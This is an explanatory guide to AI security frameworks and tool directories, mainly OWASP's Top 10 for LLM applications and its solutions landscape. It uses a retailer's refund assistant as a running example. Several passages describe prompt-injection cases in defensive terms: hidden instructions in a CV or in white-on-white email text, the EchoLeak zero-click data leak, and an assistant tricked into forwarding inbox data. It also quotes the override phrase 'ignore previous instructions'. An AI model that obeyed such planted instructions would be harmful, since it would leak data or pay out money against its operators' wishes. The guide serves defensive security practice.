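# AI security reference guides and landscape maps: what they are for and how practitioners use them

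## What AI security guides and landscape maps are

AI security reference guides are public documents that help organisations protect AI systems against attack, misuse and accident. Some list threats, while others list controls (safeguards that prevent, detect or limit harm) or advise on how to divide the work among departments. A landscape map is a document or directory that sorts available security products and open-source tools into categories so that buyers can see what exists. Volunteers, non-profits, public institutes and the staff of security vendors write most of this material and give it away. Much of it dates from 2023 or later, when companies began to build large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, into their own products.

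### An assistant that reads customer email

Suppose a retailer is adding an LLM assistant to its customer-service desk. The assistant reads incoming email, looks up the customer's order and drafts a reply. The sales department also wants it to issue small refunds by itself, which would make it an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal with little supervision.

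Before approving the project, the retailer's security lead has to decide what could go wrong, which controls the company should adopt, which of those it should buy and from whom, and who will be responsible for the assistant once it is running. Security, legal, customer service and the data team all have some claim to that responsibility, or some reason to avoid it. The order of these decisions matters because a lead who chooses products before settling on controls will probably buy whatever the vendor demonstrated best.

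### What could go wrong

Five threats recur throughout the literature. They are also the first five entries in the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list from the software-security foundation OWASP, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. A user can type it directly, or an attacker can plant it in material the model will process later, which practitioners call indirect prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate. A retailer could receive an email with "approve this refund" written in white on a white background.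 Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract company data with a single crafted email, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

Data disclosure, which OWASP calls sensitive information disclosure, happens when a system exposes confidential data through a channel that should not carry it. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a customer puts a card number in an email, the number is saved in the assistant's stored data, and weeks later it appears in a reply to somebody else.

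In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the data from which a model learns, or tampers with the model itself. A company that rents its model from a large developer can still be exposed if it trains the model further. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, assumes a typical system in which operators keep training the model on data from daily use. If the retailer does that with its old email, anyone who can write to customer service can contribute to the training data.

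A supply-chain compromise reaches the retailer through a component from outside, such as a downloaded model, dataset, software library or plugin. The retailer is exposed to this risk from the day it installs its first such component.

Excessive agency arises when a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists those as its three main causes. The retailer's assistant could have all three problems: it could delete messages although it only needs to read them (functions), log in with an account that opens every mailbox in the company (permissions), and pay refunds without anyone's approval (autonomy). Excessive agency largely determines how much damage the other failures can do. For example, an injected instruction to issue a refund is harmless if the assistant cannot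 issue one.

### Instructions and data in one channel

A security lead who learned the trade on websites will want to group prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. If the visitor types part of a command where the site expected a name, the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they send the command with blanks in it and supply the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as data whatever it contains.

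This fix depends on the engine's ability to distinguish commands from values. A language model has no equivalent ability, because the developer's instructions and the customer's email go in as one run of text with no part reserved for data. The model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from everything before it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as developers can mitigate SQL injection.

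That is a forecast, and researchers are trying to keep it from coming true. They train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, they mark outside content as data, and they build detectors for injection attempts. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack. A filter that blocks known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", does much less because attackers can always reword them.

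David C prefers a different comparison, the confused deputy problem, in which someone without privileges tricks a program that has them into acting on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but an LLM is, in the article's phrase, "inherently confusable", so the dependable limits have to be in conventional code outside the model that constrains what the system can do. Under a simple rule from an online exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. For the retailer, this means that an assistant with a customer's email in its prompt can look up only that customer's orders, and a human must approve any refund. If the business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

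Limiting access, keeping logs and vetting suppliers are as useful as ever. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call traditional security models essential but note that they miss some of the attack paths that AI opens. In application security, a weakness usually has a standard fix that a developer applies and a tester confirms. Prompt injection has only several partial measures, and a named person has to accept the risk that remains. Security leads look for guidance because choosing among these measures takes judgement.

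### Who writes the guidance

Four bodies publish most of the documents that matter here.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that became known for its list of the top ten web-application risks. According to OWASP, expert volunteers write its AI guidance, which is openly licensed and voluntary to follow.

MITRE is an American not-for-profit that operates six federally funded research centers, according to its *R&D Centers* page. Its staff maintain ATLAS, a non-binding catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with contributions from companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase.

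The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff write guidance with outside experts and revise it after public comment. NIST's best-known document on AI, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, is voluntary.

The Cloud Security Alliance is a not-for-profit with corporate members, and volunteer working groups produce its research. Its control catalogue is not law, but it also runs an assessment program called STAR, which has a public registry and authorised outside assessors, so a provider that takes part accepts some scrutiny.

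All four documents are voluntary, but a large customer can make any of them binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

### Five kinds of document

The quickest way to tell the documents apart is by what a single entry describes: a risk, an attack technique, a control, a product, or a job for people to do. These categories overlap, since OWASP's risk list and ATLAS, for instance, also contain mitigations. But the entries still show which of the retailer's decisions a document can help with.

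The standard example of a **ranked risk list** is OWASP's Top 10. For each risk, OWASP (2026) gives developers and security managers an explanation, attack scenarios and mitigations. The list is the fastest way to start working out what could go wrong, but its ranking is for LLM applications in general and doesn't take the retailer's own application into account. If the assistant can only draft replies for a human to send, excessive agency deserves less of the lead's time than its third place suggests. Kiribuchi and colleagues add that the list gives limited insight into attackers' capabilities and methods, which it does not set out to classify, and that it may not carry over well to AI systems other than LLMs.

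Each entry in an **attack-technique catalogue** describes something an attacker does. MITRE builds ATLAS, one such catalogue, from observed attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, groups that test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. These catalogues are useful for threat modelling, which means working out from a system's design what could go wrong and what to do about it. The lead can follow an attack from the first email to the stolen record and ask at each step what would interrupt it. The lead has to judge separately how likely the attack is and whether it would be worth an attacker's effort against a mid-sized retailer.

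NIST's taxonomy, a set of named categories of attacks, serves a similar purpose, with more emphasis on common vocabulary. It is thorough but not always easy to use. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that model poisoning has three different identifiers in the 2025 edition, because NIST sorts attacks first by type of system and then by the attacker's objective, and the same method can serve several objectives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is the successor, a draft dated 9 November 2026 from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. NIST has added a separate index of attacks on agents and is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft uses "SI" instead of "AI" throughout because a September 2026 executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence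 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

A **control catalogue** lists safeguards that an organisation can adopt and an auditor can check. One example is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, introduced in 2025. This kind of document bears directly on the second decision, and compliance departments like it best. Its weakness is that an organisation can have a control in place and still be unsafe. For example, an auditor may correctly record that the retailer restricts the assistant's tools, even though the restriction still allows the one tool that the white-on-white email needs.

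The lead also needs to find the controls relevant to each risk, and can use crosswalks to do this. These are tables that link the entries of one framework to those of another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

Each entry in a **landscape map** is a product or an open-source tool. OWASP's solutions landscape, now a searchable directory, sorts offerings partly by the risks in the Top 10, so the lead can draw up a shortlist in an afternoon. The entries make coverage claims, which are statements that a product addresses a given category of risk, not how often it works. David C advises buyers to beware of anything that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk.

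An **organisational guide** lists tasks, roles and policies. OWASP (2024), for example, describes how to set up a center of excellence, a standing group of security, legal, data science and operations teams that sets policy and shares expertise. NIST's framework also fits best in this group, since it deals mainly with how an organisation governs and manages risk. A guide like this helps the retailer assign responsibility up to a point, but the retailer still has to choose a person and give that person enough authority to say no to the sales department. The lead also won't learn from it which mailbox permission to remove.

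### How OWASP's AI work grew

Three of these five kinds now come from a single OWASP project, which started with one list. OWASP already had a separate guide to the subject, which Rob van der Veer founded in 2022, according to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*. It continues as the AI Exchange.

The list began in spring 2023, when Steve Wilson was collecting research on language model security and summarising it with ChatGPT. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an O'Reilly book chapter, Wilson recalls giving ChatGPT examples from the web-application list and asking for a draft in the same format. Wilson sent the result to Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, and the project started in May.

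In early 2024 the group widened its audience from developers to security executives and compliance officers, and it published a governance checklist in April. The center-of-excellence guide and the first solutions landscape came out together in October. An initiative on agents started in December, and a guide to red teaming followed in January 2025. The name no longer fitted this broader work, so in March OWASP (2025) renamed the whole project the OWASP Gen AI Security Project and made the original list one initiative within it. OWASP also gave the project flagship status, which requires a vote of the foundation's board. The project's website now lists eight initiatives, including groups on data security, threat intelligence and bills of materials for AI (inventories of a system's components). Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported another addition in June 2026, a research council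 that aims to connect academic work on agents with day-to-day security practice.

OWASP reported that the project had 5,500 members and more than 500 experts in October 2024, and nearly 8,000 members and more than 600 experts five months later. The project's history page dates the larger figures to early 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the October count. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced more than 30,000 members, but these are LinkedIn members, and joining a LinkedIn group takes one click. Surely far fewer people write the guidance; OWASP mentions hundreds of contributors to the 2026 list.

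The same announcement listed four new sponsors, including WitnessAI, which sells AI security products. The project has had a sponsorship program since November 2024, so it takes money from security vendors while maintaining a directory of what such vendors sell.

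## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and its three editions

OWASP has published three editions of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, dated 2023, 2025 and 2026. Volunteers ranked the risks in the first two by voting. For the third they also counted incidents, and the count and the vote put different risks first. OWASP renumbered the list with each new edition, so a number copied into a policy or contract can refer to a different risk in a later edition.

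### Two editions ranked by vote

The project started with a draft by Steve Wilson, who recalls in the O'Reilly chapter that he didn't tell Jeff Williams ChatGPT had written most of it. According to OWASP (2023), a team of nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors, wrote the published list. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. Small teams then worked on each entry and put it out for public review. OWASP released version 1.0 on 1 August 2023 and version 1.1 in October.

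A vote was probably the best method available, because companies had only just begun to build language models into products and there was very little to count. But a vote measures what the voters worry about, and many of these contributors worked for AI and security companies.

In a 2024 interview with ReversingLabs, a software-security company, Wilson promised "a significant new focus on data gathering" for the second edition. The project plan from OWASP (2024) named a lead for data-gathering methodology and set publication for 1 October. The edition came out seven weeks late, on 18 November 2024, with 2025 on the cover. Its ranking still came from discussion and two rounds of voting, according to the project's newsletter from OWASP (2024), so the data focus was delayed until the third edition.

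Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth place to second, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. OWASP merged model theft into unbounded consumption, which covers runaway use of computing resources, and split insecure plugin design between excessive agency and supply chain. These changes made room for two new entries. System prompt leakage is the exposure of the developer's standing instructions to the model, and vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the similarity search that many applications use to fetch documents for the model. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories and reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

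### What one entry contains

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* is a typical entry. It describes the risk and its causes, gives short examples, and then lists mitigations, attack scenarios and references. In one example, developers try out a plugin, replace it with a better one and leave the old one connected to the model.

The attack scenario is close enough to the retailer's situation that the retailer's lead could use it in a design meeting almost unchanged. A personal assistant summarises incoming email, so it needs to read messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

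OWASP lists eight mitigations for the entry. Four limit what the model can reach: fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool, narrower permissions, and no open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command on the server. OWASP also recommends that tools act with the individual user's access rights instead of a master account's, that a human approve high-impact actions, and that developers sanitize the model's inputs and outputs. The eighth, complete mediation, requires the system that holds the data or money to check every request against policy, so that authorization never depends on the model. In the retailer's case, the payment system would reject any refund above the limit, even if the assistant requested it. OWASP lists rate limits on outgoing mail separately, as a measure that reduces the damage but doesn't prevent the attack.

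An entry describes a recognisable scenario and suggests a change to the design, but leaves the details to the practitioner. For example, OWASP says that a human should approve high-impact actions, and a retailer has to decide whether a £15 refund is one.

According to NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, the 2026 prompt injection entry now describes attackers who plant text in a low-privilege channel that the organisation trusts, such as a support ticket or feedback form. This matters for a customer-service desk because the model reads the ticket and acts with its own, higher privileges. OWASP also moved the links to other frameworks from the individual entries into one appendix.

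Each of the ten entries lists several mitigations, but many of them repeat. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese IT site, reviewed the 2026 mitigations and found that six of the ten entries relied on the same few measures: least privilege, authorisation in the back-end systems, and checks on data at the point of use. A small team could reasonably start with those six. Of the other four, supply chain and poisoning need different work because the harm can enter while a team is acquiring or updating a model. Unbounded consumption needs spending limits, and misinformation needs a person or system to verify answers.

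Eric also describes a diagram in the 2026 document that sorts the risks into three rings, with ways in on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and the final harms at the centre. The amplifiers include excessive agency and improper output handling (passing the model's output to other software without checking it). A lead can use the diagram to work in a different order from the ranking, starting with the harm the business could least withstand and moving outwards to whatever leads to it.

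### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

The 2026 edition added data on real incidents to its ranking method. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Wilson told the company that the team built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, and that 6,639 records (86 per cent) had enough detail to sort. The community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

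The project leaders gave two reasons for this split: the list is a consensus product, and a single noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They said that giving the data a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when practitioners' perception differs widely from the evidence.

An example with an invented formula and scores shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose each risk gets two scores from 0 to 100, one from the voters and one from the incident record, and the final score is 0.75 times the voters' score plus 0.25 times the incident score.

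| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Final score (75/25) | Final score (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 55 |
| Excessive agency | 75 | 70 | 73.75 | 72.5 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 | 60 |
| Improper output handling | 45 | 20 | 38.75 | 32.5 |

With the 75/25 split, prompt injection keeps first place despite its poor incident score, and misinformation overtakes improper output handling, which voters had ranked higher. Prompt injection loses first place to excessive agency, by 73 to 73.5, once incidents count for 30 per cent, and it drops to third with equal weights.

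The formula also makes the voters' favourite very hard to displace. A risk with a vote of 100 scores 75 even with no recorded incidents, and a rival with a perfect incident score would need a vote above 66 to beat it. Weighting votes at three quarters and incidents at one quarter is a cautious choice for a first attempt with untried data, but OWASP could have defended other weights.

The published results rule out one simple method, averaging the two rankings. Prompt injection came first in the vote and would have come eleventh at best in the record, so its weighted average rank would be 3.5 at best. Sensitive information disclosure is the entry on which the vote and the data fully agree, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by the application-security vendor Invicti. If it ranked second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place. OWASP must have combined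 the two rankings in some other way, perhaps using scores or the tiers that the project leaders mention.

The incident counts also depend on how accurately the classifiers label the data. Random errors would make the counts slightly less precise, but systematically putting one kind of attack in the wrong category would bias them. Prompt injection is the kind of risk that could be misclassified this way.

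### The missing prompt injection incidents

If the ranking had used incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The 2026 document attributes this to a "defense effect": security teams work so hard to stop injection that few clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the risk.

This could well be true, since good defences can reduce the number of recorded incidents without making the threat less important. But the explanation is a little too convenient, because it lets OWASP treat either a high or a low count as evidence that prompt injection is important. OWASP could make the same case for improper output handling, against which web developers have had standard defences for decades, yet that entry fell from fifth place to tenth.

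SQL injection is an awkward comparison for OWASP here. It still appears often in vulnerability databases, even though parameterised queries defend against it, because much software is written without them. Defences against prompt injection are weaker, so it would be odd if they had done more to keep it out of those databases.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which also seems to conflict with the defence effect. The two claims are compatible if the successful defences are outside the model. An attacker might fool the assistant into attempting something it has no permission to do, leaving no incident worth reporting. In that case, the low count is due to access controls and shouldn't reassure a company that lacks them.

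There are at least two more explanations, and neither assumes that defences are good. One is that vulnerability databases miss these attacks because they mainly record flaws in products that many organisations use. If someone tricks the retailer's own assistant into paying a refund, the retailer may never notice, and if it does, it will fix the prompt without reporting the attack.

The low count may also reflect how incidents are labelled. Prompt injection is a method of attack, but people tend to describe an incident by its result. An attack using EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, begins with an injected email and ends with a leak of company data. A classifier could defensibly file it under prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure. If OWASP's classifiers favoured the result, they would have moved injection incidents into other categories, and the low count would not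 measure how often injection occurs.

Practitioners may also overrate the risk because it has been famous since 2022, it makes for good conference demonstrations, and many companies sell protection against it.

The easiest way to tell these explanations apart would be to have people label a sample of the 6,639 records by first cause as well as result. If injection turned out to be the first cause of many data leaks, labelling would be a large part of the explanation.

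Logs of blocked attempts would help with the rest. If defence keeps the count low, well-defended companies should be stopping a steady stream of serious attacks, whereas if the risk is overrated, they should be stopping mostly curious users and researchers. Comparing losses at companies with strong and weak controls would be better still. Investigators would have to look for incidents at the weaker companies, which probably keep worse logs too. Red-team tests with the defences on and off can show that a defence works, but not that criminals would bother to attack.

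Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route of attack. If strong defences explain the low count for text, incidents of this newer kind should start to appear in the record. If several years pass and they don't, the vote will be harder to justify.

The incident data doesn't currently support ranking prompt injection first, and the defence effect is a plausible but untested guess. The better argument for a high ranking is that instructions and data share a channel, which doesn't depend on incident counts. The retailer can act without settling the ranking. OWASP's main advice in 2026 is much the same as David C's, to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds, and the lead would want that limit wherever injection ranked.

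### Misinformation, which the voters ranked low

By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap of any entry. It finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

The 2023 edition called this entry overreliance and treated it as a problem with users who trust the model too much. OWASP now defines it as wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that looks credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. By 2026, wrong answers often go to another program. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, after which an engineer spends three hours looking for a flaw that doesn't exist. Similarly, a retailer's assistant could invent a 90-day returns policy and, if it can issue refunds, pay customers under that policy.

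Advait Patel, a cloud-security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners are focused on, while the data measure what has caused harm. That seems to explain part of why security people ranked it so low, but many security teams probably also regard a wrong answer as somebody else's problem because there is no attacker.

The high count for misinformation needs the same caution as the low count for injection. Anyone can recognise a wrong answer once it has caused embarrassment, and a database of AI harms is likely to include such cases, while a successful injection may leave no visible trace. The database therefore probably overstates misinformation relative to injection, by an unknown amount.

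Even if the record is discounted heavily, a risk near the top of it should not be near the bottom of anyone's list. The practical difficulty is deciding who is responsible for the risk. If the retailer's security lead decides that wrong answers are for customer service to handle, and customer service assumes that security has tested the assistant, nobody will check what the assistant says about the returns policy.

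### The other large moves

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and both the vote and the incident data supported the move. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, said in the OWASP release that the two agree most clearly on this entry. Respan (2026), another vendor, reports instead that OWASP has most confidence in the entry for sensitive information disclosure. Either way, the result for excessive agency is easier to trust than the one for prompt injection. The Japanese column by NTTデータ先端技術 adds that OWASP made no notable additions to the entry's text, so a broader definition can't explain the rise. By then, more companies had given models tools and permissions and regretted doing so.

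Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency" if it is directed at the right thing. He argues that a system can repair its own security gaps only if the AI has enough freedom, and that adding more and more approval steps will leave organisations with something less capable and less secure. His point about approvals has some merit, since people who approve two hundred refunds a day stop reading them. But his argument is about systems that need to make repairs. A refund assistant doesn't need to, and the retailer loses nothing by removing its ability to delete mail.

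Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, the largest climb on the list, although Invicti says excessive agency climbed the most. An attacker can now start very expensive computation at almost no cost. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, as the agent reasons at length, calls other services and retries what failed. Limiting the number of chat messages doesn't help much. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on an agent's steps, and automatic cut-offs.

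Improper output handling fell furthest in the ranking, even though OWASP widened the entry to include insecure code written by AI assistants. The ranks are relative, so an entry can fall without its risk shrinking. A company that lets a model write database queries should still treat improper output handling as urgent.

### When the same code means something else

OWASP numbers its risks by rank, so each time the ranking changes the codes change with it.

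| Code | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Hidden context exposure is the new name for system prompt leakage. The entry now also covers descriptions of the model's tools, retrieved policy text and anything else the application shows to the model but not to the user.

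LLM01 is the only code that has meant the same thing in all three editions. The numbering changed even before the first release, since LLM06 stood for permission issues in a draft from OWASP (2023).

Suppose that in early 2024 the retailer's privacy officer wrote into the purchasing policy that "suppliers must have controls for LLM06", meaning leaks of customer data. A supplier who read the clause in 2025 would have checked its model's permissions. A supplier who reads it today would find that LLM06 now refers to unbounded consumption, confirm that it caps spending, and sign in good faith. The retailer would then have a written assurance about the supplier's computing bill instead of the one it wanted about customer data.

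Including the year in a risk's code prevents confusion between editions. LLM06:25 can only mean excessive agency (OWASP itself writes the year in full, as LLM06:2025). Writing the risk's name next to the code is safer still, because a reader with the wrong edition open will see that the name and code don't match.

Updating a document that cites an older edition takes more than replacing the category numbers. Most categories have one successor, but insecure plugin design has two, so someone has to read the old clause and decide whether it was about what a plugin may do or where it came from. A test that covered system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition may cover too little for hidden context exposure in the 2026 edition. Respan publishes a table that traces every category through the three editions, and OWASP keeps the original entries online under *Top 10 for LLMs and Gen AI Apps 2023-24*.

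Old codes stay in use long after the list changes, and not only in contracts. SecurityElites' *OWASP Top 10 LLM Vulnerabilities 2026* describes a well-known case in which Samsung engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT and labels it LLM06, the correct code in the 2023 edition. Simpson's (2026) *Guide to the OWASP LLM Top 10*, published in October, advertises coverage of model theft, which last had its own entry in 2023. Some research papers from September 2026 still follow the 2025 list, presumably because the researchers sorted their data before the new one came out.

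OWASP's own website was also out of date when Eric checked it on 5 August and again on 12 August 2026. The main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was already available on a separate resources page. Anyone who copied codes from the main page would have got the wrong ones. It is better to check the resources page for the newest document and note the date of the check.

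### Keeping up between editions

More than twenty months passed between the second and third editions. In that time, agents went from a novelty to a normal product, but the 2025 list had only one entry that dealt directly with them.

OWASP's main response was a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP dated it 2026 but published it on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Its entries, coded ASI01 to ASI10, include goal hijacking (an attacker redirects the agent to a different goal), tool misuse, abuse of the agent's identity and privileges, poisoned memory, and rogue agents. The others cover the supply chain, unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one agent to the next, and people's tendency to trust agents too readily.

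According to the 2026 LLM edition, the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model becomes an actor, with tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026), a vendor's post from July, describes the two as a model layer and an execution layer. The retailer's assistant is mostly a component while it drafts replies for a human to send. Once it pays refunds by itself, the lead needs the agentic list too.

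The two lists overlap. A model with too many permissions counts as excessive agency on the first list and can also count as tool misuse or privilege abuse on the second. Two testers could report the same fault under different codes, and a manager who adds up the findings would count it twice. OWASP advises reading both lists. The lead should also pick one code as the main label for each finding and keep the other as a cross-reference.

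The two lists come out on separate cycles, so anyone maintaining a policy that cites both has to track two edition dates. The agentic list has had only one edition, so its codes have not yet changed. If OWASP reorders it as it did the LLM list, ASI03 will refer to a different risk, as LLM06 now does.

OWASP also publishes quarterly round-ups of incidents and exploits, which reach practitioners much sooner than a new edition can. These cases are more useful to a working team than a change in rank. The lead can check whether each attack would have worked against the retailer's assistant last month, and if so, the team has something to fix, whatever its rank in the Top 10. Readers can't judge from the round-ups how common an attack is, because someone chooses the cases and interesting attacks are easier to write about.

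## The OWASP Solutions Landscape and its directory of tools

Once the retailer's lead has decided which risks matter, they can look for tools in OWASP's Solutions Landscape, a map of products and open-source tools published as a series of dated documents and as an online directory. Each entry places a tool at one or more stages in the life of an AI application, and most entries also list the codes of the risks the tool is supposed to address. The map is a good way to find out which tools exist, but it is much weaker evidence that any of them work.

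### How the map is built

The map divides an application's life into nine stages, from the first plans to long-term governance. *AI Security Solutions for LLM GenAI Apps*, an article from the consultancy Elevate Consult, lists the stages in order and notes that each pairs ordinary development work with security tasks. For the retailer's assistant, the stages would look roughly like this.

| Stage | What the retailer does | Examples of security work |
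|---|---|---|
| Scope and plan | Decides what the assistant may read and do | Threat modelling, assessing suppliers |
| Augment and fine-tune data | Prepares old emails and the returns policy for the model | Removing card numbers, checking where data came from |
| Develop and experiment | Writes prompts and connects the order database | Scanning code and software libraries for flaws |
| Test and evaluate | Tries the assistant on sample emails | Adversarial testing |
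| Release | Approves a version | Signing the model, listing its components |
| Deploy | Connects the assistant to the live mailbox | Checking network settings and access |
| Operate | Answers customers | Filtering prompts, preventing data leaks |
| Monitor | Watches logs and costs | Sending alerts about odd behaviour |
| Govern | Reviews who may change the assistant | Auditing access, tracking compliance |

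Teruhiro Tagomori of NRI Security Technologies, a Japanese company with a service listed in the directory, said in OWASP's launch announcement that laying out the tasks by stage helps teams find gaps in their defences. That seems right, since a company can easily own three tools that monitor a running model and none that checks a model before it is installed.

The map also sorts tools by type, and OWASP's *Solutions Reference Guide Q2_Q3'25* (2025) highlights three of the newer types. An LLM firewall sits between users and the model, inspects traffic in both directions and blocks whatever looks like an attack or a leak. Guardrails are rules and checks on a model's inputs, outputs and actions, and developers often build them into the application. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) inventories a company's models, data and settings and flags the dangerous ones, such as a training dataset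 that anyone can download.

Firewalls and guardrails overlap so much that one product can be both. WebOrion Protector Plus, for example, is a firewall with an add-on that includes guardrails, according to its description on OWASP's *LLM07* page. Posture management tools are different because they mostly find mistakes that somebody else has to fix.

### Who writes the entries

Anyone can propose an entry through a web form. OWASP reviews each submission "for accuracy" and says it will reject descriptions that mention competing products or include competitive positioning. OWASP doesn't mention test results or other evidence for the risk codes in its instructions.

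To review an entry for accuracy, a volunteer could confirm in a few minutes that the product exists and that its description matches the company's website. Testing whether the product reduces excessive agency would take a test environment and probably several days. The quick check is more likely, because the number of providers on the map has grown from about 50 to more than 170, according to AllMind AI's *OWASP GenAI Security Project Gets New Update, Tools Matrix*, a short news summary. Despite the ban on competitive positioning, the directory describes Unstructured.io, which prepares documents for language models, as "the leading provider of LLM data preprocessing solutions".

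OWASP acknowledges the main limitation of its directory, the *AI Security Landscape*, by describing it in the introduction as "not a comprehensive list or an endorsement but a community resource". In May 2026, when the directory was called the *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, OWASP also promised in the introduction that it reviewed contributions for accuracy. By December, that sentence was no longer there.

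### A search for the refund assistant

In September 2026 OWASP expanded the directory to offer three views of the market: generative AI, agentic AI and red teaming. In early December visitors could filter by view, stage, and whether a tool was commercial or open source. The displayed filters did not include risk, so anyone interested in a particular risk had to check the codes on the entries.

Suppose the lead worries most about excessive agency, because the assistant will soon be able to issue refunds, and wants a tool for the Operate stage, when the assistant is running. Three of the 21 entries on display matched, and their vendors used three sets of codes to claim coverage of excessive agency or a similar risk. Aim Security's platform had LLM08:23, the 2023 code for excessive agency. ForceAI Security's agent platform had LLM06:25, the 2025 code for the same risk. NeuralTrust's runtime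 firewall, in the agentic view, had ASI02:26 and ASI03:26, for tool misuse and privilege abuse.

The descriptions narrow this down further. ForceAI's product helps security teams build agents for their own operations centre, so it isn't meant for a customer-service desk. Aim's platform covers custom-built applications, which would include the retailer's, but its description omits how it would limit a refund. NeuralTrust's product looks closest, since it enforces policies on agents, tools and the connections between them, and allows human oversight. After perhaps ten minutes, less time than a search engine would have taken, the lead has two companies to call.

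The lead still doesn't know the price, where the vendor would send customers' emails, or whether the product can work with the retailer's payment system. The entries don't give error rates either, and a vendor's headline figure would not be enough to judge a tool by. Straiker, a sponsor of the project, advertises "99% detection accuracy" on OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* page. This could mean that a tool catches 99 per cent of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones. In that case, if the retailer receives 10,000 emails a day and ten are malicious, the tool would catch nearly all ten but also hold up about 100 genuine ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged emails would be malicious.

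The directory also leaves out the cheapest control, which is removing or limiting the assistant's permissions. Making the mailbox read-only and having the payment system reject refunds over £50 would considerably reduce excessive agency, but vendors don't submit entries for changes like these. A lead who starts from the map may therefore buy a product to supervise a permission the assistant never needed. It makes more sense to remove unnecessary permissions first and then look for tools to address the remaining risks.

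### Products that cover everything

In May 2026 the directory showed roughly 70 tools, and at least nine of them carried all ten codes from the 2023 list. One was MITRE ATLAS, which can help a team understand many kinds of attacks but doesn't block them. The others included commercial platforms from Securiti and Lakera, a toolkit from Infosys, and StrideGPT, which helps with threat modelling.

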